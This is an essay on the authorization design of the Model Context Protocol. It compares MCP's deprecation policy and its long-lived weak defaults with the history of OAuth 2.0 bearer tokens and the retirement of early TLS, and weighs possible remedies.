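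All four breaking changes concern how clients and servers exchange messages. According to the Model Context Protocol project, operators can now run a server behind an ordinary load balancer without a shared session store. The maintainers were willing to break existing software to make servers easier to run at scale, so they could presumably have broken it for security too, for example by making authorization compulsory for remote servers that handle private data. A more charitable explanation for why they didn't is that the June 2025 revision had already fixed the authorization mistake that most needed a breaking change.

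Changing the text is also easier than changing running servers, because MCP's maintainers can replace a rule within months but a server's owner may never read the new one. WorkOS (2026), another seller of login software, wrote in September that developers still widely omitted two requirements from June 2025: naming the intended server in a token request and checking a token's audience. The company benefits if readers worry about this, but its claim fits the scans of running servers described earlier.

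### What the deprecation policy promises

Until 2026, MCP had no regular way to retire a feature. It added batching, which let a client send several messages together, in March 2025 and removed it in June without warning. The March revision also replaced an older connection method, which was then listed as deprecated for more than a year with no removal date.

The Model Context Protocol project's policy, adopted with the July revision, defines three states for features. Developers should implement active features. Deprecated features still work, but new software should not use them. Removed features are no longer in the specification. At least twelve months must pass between the release that deprecates a feature and the release that removes it. The core maintainers can shorten this to 90 days if there is a published security advisory or a documented attack, and no way to fix the problem in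 place.

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists 28 July 2027 as the earliest date a new revision could drop dynamic registration. The maintainers may keep it longer, since the policy sets no latest date. They had removed nothing under the policy when they published the list. Developers also don't have to remove a feature from their software when it leaves the specification.

The policy acknowledges other gaps. The best-supported official software kits must mark deprecated features, but the messages themselves contain no warning for developers who don't use these kits. If a kit supports only the latest revision, a developer who rarely updates may go straight from a version without the warning to one without the feature. The project has no shared data on how many people use each feature, so the maintainers may have to guess how much removing one would break.

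Large companies at a maintainers' meeting in New York described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt". Commercial users also pay to maintain old options, so they don't always want to keep them, which is a reason to expect the maintainers to use the policy.

### What has stayed the same

Four weaknesses have survived every revision since the one that introduced them, but compatibility doesn't explain all of them equally well.

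Dynamic registration is the clearest case of lock-in. MCP keeps it for authorization servers that don't support the newer method. It was never common outside MCP. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, cites an Obsidian Security test in which only 4% of 660 standard authorization endpoints supported it. MCP's early recommendation therefore encouraged developers to build something that most existing login systems lacked, and the project now has to support it.

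Optional authorization looks more like a choice. The March and June 2025 revisions make it optional in the same words, and the July 2026 revision keeps the rule. Some public tools don't need a login, so the maintainers may still agree with their original decision.

MCP has also kept bearer tokens and coarse scopes throughout. A common vocabulary for scopes would require thousands of servers to redefine or translate their labels. In this case adoption does make the change harder, since agreeing on the labels would have been much easier when there were only a few servers.

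The premise about attackers depends on who chooses the weak option. With dynamic registration, the attacker chooses it. He can register his own client under a misleading name even if every honest client uses a metadata document, so the old method endangers all of the server's users. A caller can likewise choose an old version of MCP if the server still accepts it. For example, on an unpatched agentgateway that still accepts older revisions, an attacker could use one of them to exploit the session flaw described earlier, even though the newer revision has no sessions.

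By contrast, other customers' use of bearer tokens doesn't weaken the invoice agent's protection if the payment server checks that the agent's token is tied to its key. Maintainers should therefore retire options like open registration first, because upgrading doesn't protect users from them.

### OAuth's choice of bearer tokens

A similar dispute arose over OAuth 2.0 long before MCP. In OAuth 1.0, clients signed their requests. OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts web connections.

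In September 2010, Hammer-Lahav, the draft's editor, objected to a text that would read to a newcomer "as if bearer tokens are the default way to go" (*Basic signature support in the core specification*, Hammer-Lahav, 2010). Dick Hardt answered that the draft was already complete for many existing uses and that anyone who needed signatures could refer to a separate specification. Hammer-Lahav replied that developers often set up TLS wrongly in their clients, which removes much of its protection.

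In July 2012 the editor, by then writing as Eran Hammer, resigned and withdrew his name from the standard. His post *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (copy saved by Strubbl, 2017) lists a dozen matters the working group had left open, including which type of token to require. He complained that "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". As an early example of lock-in, he noted that Facebook was still running a draft from a year and a half earlier. He saw no reason for it to update, because a client written for Facebook was unlikely to work with any other provider.

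The other side also had good arguments. *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, a reply on the website goland.org to another of Hammer's articles, argues that short lifetimes and audience checks greatly reduce what a thief can do with a token. It also finds that OAuth 1.0's signatures protected less than they seemed to, because they didn't cover the server's responses or the bodies of requests in formats such as JSON, which MCP uses. An attacker who got past TLS could therefore have changed the payee in a signed JSON request. To stop the attacker from repeating a request, the server would have had to remember every earlier one, which large services were unlikely to do.

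Hammer correctly predicted that OAuth 2.0 would become widespread despite its faults and that token theft would be a problem. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* cites numerous published thefts of tokens from OAuth systems, including a prominent case at GitHub. DPoP became a standard in September 2023, eleven years after OAuth 2.0. A service can add DPoP without replacing OAuth, so the original choice of OAuth 2.0 did not prevent a repair.

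But most services don't have to make the repair. WorkOS reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and that FAPI 2.0, a security profile for open banking, accepts it as one of two ways to tie tokens to keys. OAuth 2.1 and MCP only recommend tying tokens to keys, so bearer tokens remain the default fourteen years after Hammer resigned. This is strong evidence that defaults persist, but it doesn't show that a stricter OAuth 2.0 would have been adopted as widely.

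### How browsers retired early TLS

TLS shows that an entire industry can retire a weak option. The IETF published version 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. The early versions relied on SHA-1, a data-fingerprinting method that is now too weak. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) states that an attacker who could carry out 2⁷⁷ operations could attempt a downgrade attack, which makes two parties use an older version than they need to.

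In October 2018, the makers of Firefox, Chrome, Edge and Safari announced that they would drop the two early versions of TLS. Mozilla's *Removing Old Versions of TLS* (2018) gave 17 months' notice. Mozilla had found that only 0.1% of Firefox connections used version 1.1, and it cited an estimate that 94% of sites already supported 1.2. Benjamin's *Intent to Deprecate* (2018) described Chrome's plan to warn developers first and then refuse connections that used the old versions.

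Many sites ignored the warnings, and Netcraft's *Browsers on track to block 850,000 TLS 1.0 sites* found banks and governments among them. Mozilla's *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020) reports that Firefox switched the old versions back on in March 2020 so that people could reach sites with critical information, and that Mozilla planned to disable them again in the release of 30 June. Users could still restore them for every site by clicking one button, and a reader of Mozilla's post complained that people in a hurry would click it without reading the message.

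The IETF prohibited TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021, thirteen years after it published their replacement. "Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1" (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) had to amend 84 other standards that referred to the old versions, including OAuth 2.0.

Browser makers had advantages that MCP's maintainers lack. A few companies made most of the browsers people used, so a site that didn't upgrade would have lost most of its visitors. Those companies could also measure use of the old versions before removing them. MCP has a few large client applications, and the companies that make them could also refuse old servers together. But many agents run on software that a company wrote for itself, and that company can keep an old option for as long as it likes.

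### The cost of waiting

People connect agents to tools without waiting for a better design. Before March 2025, MCP servers that needed credentials had no common method, and a fixed key was the easiest solution. Many servers still use one. A private scheme can lock in its users too, and nobody outside the company can inspect it or propose a correction. MCP's March 2025 design was bad, but it was public, which helped people correct it by June.

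Delay also leaves room for competing drafts. DPoP works only with HTTP, so it can't protect agents that use other connections. In September 2025, two Cisco engineers proposed a general version in *Application-Agnostic Demonstration Proof of Possession (DPoP) Framework* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2025). A July 2026 draft called EPOP, published through the IETF (2026), covers much of the same gap and lists MCP among its targets. Competition may produce a better design, but until one of the drafts wins, a developer who implements either may have to replace it.

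Choosing between combining existing standards and starting afresh largely means choosing between two kinds of lock-in. AIMS, the proposal to treat agents as workloads, uses protocols that companies already run. Its users benefit from years of fixes to those protocols, but they also inherit OAuth's optional parts and its usual reliance on bearer tokens. Hardt's AAuth requires every agent to sign its requests from the beginning, which is possible because it has no old clients to support. In 2010, by contrast, Hardt defended leaving signatures to a separate specification.

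A new protocol is also an early standard, and people have had little time to find its faults. If AAuth became popular next year, its reliance on the person server might be as hard to remove as bearer tokens are now. OAuth would also remain in use, and a payment server that accepted both protocols would give attackers two systems to test. A new protocol is therefore most attractive for services that can refuse OAuth entirely, such as a new network for payments between agents. Tightening OAuth seems less risky for existing mailboxes and databases, since their owners will have to keep it running anyway.

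### What each remedy would cost

A mandatory minimum would address weak defaults most directly. MCP could require authorization for any remote server that handles private data or payments, and key-bound tokens for payments above some amount. FAPI and Bluesky show that a demanding profile can attract users when an industry or network needs it. However, some clients could no longer connect to some servers, and developers who found the minimum too difficult might go back to private keys and stop following MCP altogether. Limiting the strict rules to risky tools would reduce this problem, but somebody would have to decide which tools are risky, and a developer could understate the risk.

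An expiry date gives everyone the same deadline. MCP's policy sets only an earliest removal date, so adding a latest date would be useful, at least for dynamic registration. But as the TLS case shows, some important services will miss any deadline, and the maintainers must then choose between breaking them and losing credibility. The twelve-month notice period also gives attackers a long time to exploit a known weakness. The 90-day exception probably wouldn't apply to open registration, because a server can already reduce the danger by restricting reply addresses.

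Extension points make a design easier to repair. Engineers used OAuth's to add DPoP, and MCP now has a standard field in which clients and servers declare the extensions they support. But optional extensions mainly protect people who already care about security. They also multiply the combinations that developers have to test, which was part of Hammer's complaint. An extension that works well in practice should eventually become compulsory, as is planned for the issuer name in MCP login replies.

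Downgrade protection is useful while old and new versions coexist. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 agrees to use an older version, it puts a fixed marker in a random number that it sends. A client that also supports 1.3 recognizes the marker as a sign of interference and closes the connection. This adds almost no overhead, but it can't help if one side supports only the old version.

MCP needs a different kind of protection, because each request now includes its protocol version and HTTPS already prevents outsiders from changing it. The danger is that a caller can deliberately request an old version. The payment server can set a minimum, such as the June 2025 revision, and return an error for anything older. It can do this without waiting for the maintainers, but it will lose any customer whose agent can't upgrade.
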